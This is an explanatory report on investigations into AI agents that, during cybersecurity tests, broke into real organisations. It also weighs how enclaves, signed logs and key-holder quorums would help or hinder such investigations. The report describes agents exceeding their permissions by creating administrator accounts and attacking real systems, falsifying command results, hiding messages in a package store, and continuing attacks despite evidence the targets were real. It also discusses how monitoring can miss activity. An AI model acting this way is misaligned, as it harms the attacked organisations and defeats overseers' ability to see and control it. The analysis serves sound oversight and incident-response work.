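OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR also admits that it thought about whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced its judgement during editing, though it stands by its findings.

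### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the attack. Without the stored transcripts, the attacks might have gone undiscovered.

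In July, Anthropic considered the cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they often wrote that the systems they were attacking were simulated. In September, Anthropic revised this explanation, blaming biased reasoning and recklessness. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

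The best evidence for the change came from running the models again. Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. With clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had seemed better behaved in July because it stopped once it recognised a real target. In most repeat runs it continued, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

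Anthropic also analysed activations, with weaker results suggesting that Mythos 5's statements sometimes differed from its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state reflected. The resampling required the right version of the model and control over the text it received, but no access to its internals.

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. It found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe. It could not identify a single cause in the models' training.

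METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than its arrangement with OpenAI. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions another incident, which AISI reported on August 4. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

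### The European Commission's questions

According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the European Commission's AI Office also found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. It sent both companies questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission had asked the companies for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected organisations in the EU. It confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

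The AI Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether this exemption covers models that escape from a test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption did apply, the Commission might have no power to investigate a model that was never intended for release, like the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

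### What an enclave would hide

There seems to be no published investigation of a serious incident inside an enclave, so an enclave's likely effects on an investigation have to be inferred from how enclaves work and from what responders did in July.

OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started, and preserved stored files. If the server had been running in an enclave designed to exclude administrators, the responders would have had no shell, debugger or readable copy of its memory. They could still have observed network traffic and switched the machine off. OpenAI is now adding sensors to its host machines, but a sensor outside an enclave could not detect what was happening inside it.

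The encryption would conceal an intruder as well as the weights. If an agent took over an approved program after startup, the original attestation would still look valid, and the security team could not inspect the program's memory. The developer could build monitoring into the program, but would have to decide in advance what to record, which is difficult when models do something unexpected. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a store of software packages, and investigators could reconstruct the messages because OpenAI had copied the store. It held about 20 million files and directories, of which roughly 1.2 million belonged to the messages. A log designed only to count package downloads would probably have missed them.

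The incident is also an argument for enclaves. On July 19, agents gained administrator rights over a cluster at OpenAI, along with login tokens for a service that stores secrets. Enclaves are meant to protect weights from an attacker with that kind of control.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which answers AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, shows how far a working service can go in excluding administrators. As Apple described the design in 2024, its staff have no remote shell or interactive debugger on the servers, even during a severe outage. The servers have no general-purpose logging, and only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave them. Each server deletes a user's data after answering the request. Apple also records its software releases in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite, and a user's device sends data only to servers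 that prove they are running a listed release.

An investigator studying a harmful answer from such a service could identify the software but would have no transcript unless the user had kept one. The transcript would be missing because Apple promises its users privacy, not because enclaves in general prevent storing one. An AI developer that mainly wanted to protect its weights could store encrypted transcripts, including the model's written reasoning, and let approved programs search them.

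Limits on outgoing data would make it hard to move those records out to search them. If METR's 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens at four bytes each, they would fill 26 gigabytes. Sending that much out would take more than two and a half years under RAND's suggested annual limit for a one-terabyte model. Compression would help, but a search as large as Anthropic's would still have to run inside.

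### What signed records can prove

Enclaves could also give investigators evidence they lacked in July. METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted and on OpenAI's account of the main model. Signed statements like those in *Attestable Audits* could tie each transcript to the exact weights and code that produced it.

The system could also reveal later changes to the transcript. Each log entry would include a hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry would invalidate every hash after it. The enclave would regularly sign the latest hash and send it to an independent organisation. Otherwise, someone who controlled the storage could delete the most recent entries, and the shorter log would still look complete.

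Such a log proves that nobody has changed an entry since the system wrote it, but it doesn't prove that the entry was true. It would preserve the false command results that METR found, and it would omit any event that the developer had not set it up to record. To catch falsified results, the developer would need a second record that the agent could not reach, such as network traffic logs. Investigators would also need to know which physical machines had signed the records, because a forged attestation could make all of them unreliable.

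### Preserving the model and running it again

After the attack, OpenAI encrypted the main model, moved its checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) to restricted storage and removed the copies researchers had been using. It told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use the model either. This kept a dangerous model under control and apparently preserved the evidence, but METR could not run the kind of experiment that later changed Anthropic's explanation.

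A developer could avoid this conflict by preserving the encrypted checkpoint, its hash, the decryption key and the software that ran it. Investigators could then send a transcript to an approved program in an enclave, change one piece of evidence in it and see what the model does next. Only the new text, or perhaps a probe score, would have to leave the enclave. To study how a behaviour developed, investigators would also need checkpoints from earlier in training.

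Investigators would need to repeat each test many times, because they would learn very little from a single repeat about how often a model misbehaves. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The Hugging Face attack would be harder to reproduce because about 700 agents took part and influenced one another, and the outside systems have since changed. Investigators could still restart individual agents from their transcripts and supply the recorded responses.

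An enclave alone would not make these experiments safe. It protects the model from people outside, but it doesn't stop the model from attacking outside systems if the program has a network connection. The repeat runs would need a separate sandbox with no internet access.

### Emergency access

The approved tools will sometimes be inadequate, for example if investigators suspect that someone has tampered with the weights or the tools. A developer could prepare for this by splitting the decryption key among several people and requiring a quorum of them to decrypt the weights. None of the companies' accounts describes such a procedure, so the case for it here rests on its design rather than on experience.

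Emergency access to the weights can be slow, because responders can stop a model without the key by cutting its power or network connection. OpenAI now expects staff to pause suspicious activity if they cannot rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes, whereas METR's investigation began eight days after OpenAI's public disclosure and continued for weeks. A delay of a day or two before opening the weights would therefore do little harm to an investigation, and would give others time to object to an improper request.

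The quorum could first release the key to an enclave running new investigation tools. If that failed, it could authorise decryption on an isolated computer, where named investigators could examine the weights directly. This would restore the human access that the lock was supposed to eliminate. Dishonest key holders could use the same route, and so could a government that forced key holders to cooperate.

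The choice of key holders also determines who can refuse an investigation. Suppose three company executives and two outsiders each hold a share of the key, and any four of them can open the model. The company can't open it alone, but any two executives can block the outsiders by refusing. If the two outsiders could open it without the company, investigators would no longer need the company's consent, but a thief would have to win over only those two people.
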